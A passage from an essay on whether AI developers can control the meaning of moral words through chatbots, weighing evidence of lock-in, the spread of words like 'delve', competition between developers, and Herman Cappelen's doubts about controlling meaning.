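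This is weak evidence of lock-in. The data show what people asked about, which can change while their beliefs stay the same. For example, a new version that was better at helping with school essays might have attracted more requests on the same few subjects. The decline also doesn't show that the newer versions had learned their users' opinions, the step that distinguishes lock-in from ordinary influence. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomized experiments.

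In the mathematical model of lock-in, chance errors determine which false belief takes hold. Nobody chooses that belief, so lock-in, even if real, is not a form of control. Developers could gain power from the feedback loop if it amplified a deliberate push as strongly as it amplifies errors, but the study doesn't test this.

### What limits a developer's power?

The spread of marker words such as "delve" seems to have been an accident, probably a side effect of preference tuning, so it doesn't show that a company could popularize a word of its choice. Yakura and colleagues did manage this with "couch" and "sofa" in their picture-guessing game, but only for a few minutes, and with words that nobody had a reason to defend. The mother chose "unfair" to make an accusation, so she might object if an assistant removed it.

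People can also resist this influence. In podcasts, "delve" fell back to roughly its expected level, perhaps because speakers deliberately avoided it. But if assistants removed "unfair" from thousands of letters, people would have no unusual word to notice and avoid.

Competition between developers is a stronger limit. Republican theorists hold that making people less dependent on a powerful party can reduce domination, and a parent who dislikes one assistant can switch to another. Models from different developers share many habits, so switching won't always help. It also doesn't help the head teacher, who has to read letters written with whichever assistants the parents chose. Still, models differ enough that one company couldn't settle how a moral word is used unless its rivals pushed in the same direction, deliberately or not.

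Schools, newspapers, courts and dictionaries also influence moral language. A newspaper's editors can choose the words their reporters use for a killing or a protest without consulting readers, but everyone can read the same article and criticise the choice. A chatbot's answers are private and vary from person to person, so each user sees only a tiny sample and can't easily tell whether there is a pattern. Journalists, teachers and lawyers also use chatbots, so they may not remain fully independent of the chatbots' influence.

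### Can anyone control what a word means?

The philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone has this kind of power. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that the processes that determine what words mean are mostly outside our control and too complicated for us to understand. As an externalist, he thinks meaning depends on factors including a word's history and how experts use it, and that no person or group controls all of them. He still thinks people should try to improve their concepts, but without expecting to steer the result.

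If he is right, developers can't control the meaning of "harm" either. A company could instruct its chatbot to call every telling-off "harm" and still not know whether the word's meaning would change as intended, change in a way nobody wanted, or stay the same while millions of people misused the word. This counts against the claim that developers dominate people by controlling meanings. It also means that a developer with good intentions couldn't promise to improve a moral concept.

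A use theorist might be less doubtful, since a company that changed how most people use a word, and made the change last long enough, would have changed the word's meaning. But the company would have to overcome all the limits above and keep influencing usage for years.

Even so, Cappelen's argument allows for a narrower kind of power, because people can control how an institution applies a word without changing what it means. The lawyers who wrote the torture memo could influence interrogations without changing the English language, because interrogators followed their definition. If a school bans "harmful" behaviour and its staff ask a chatbot what counts, the chatbot's answer could determine which pupils they send home, even if everyone else uses "harmful" differently.
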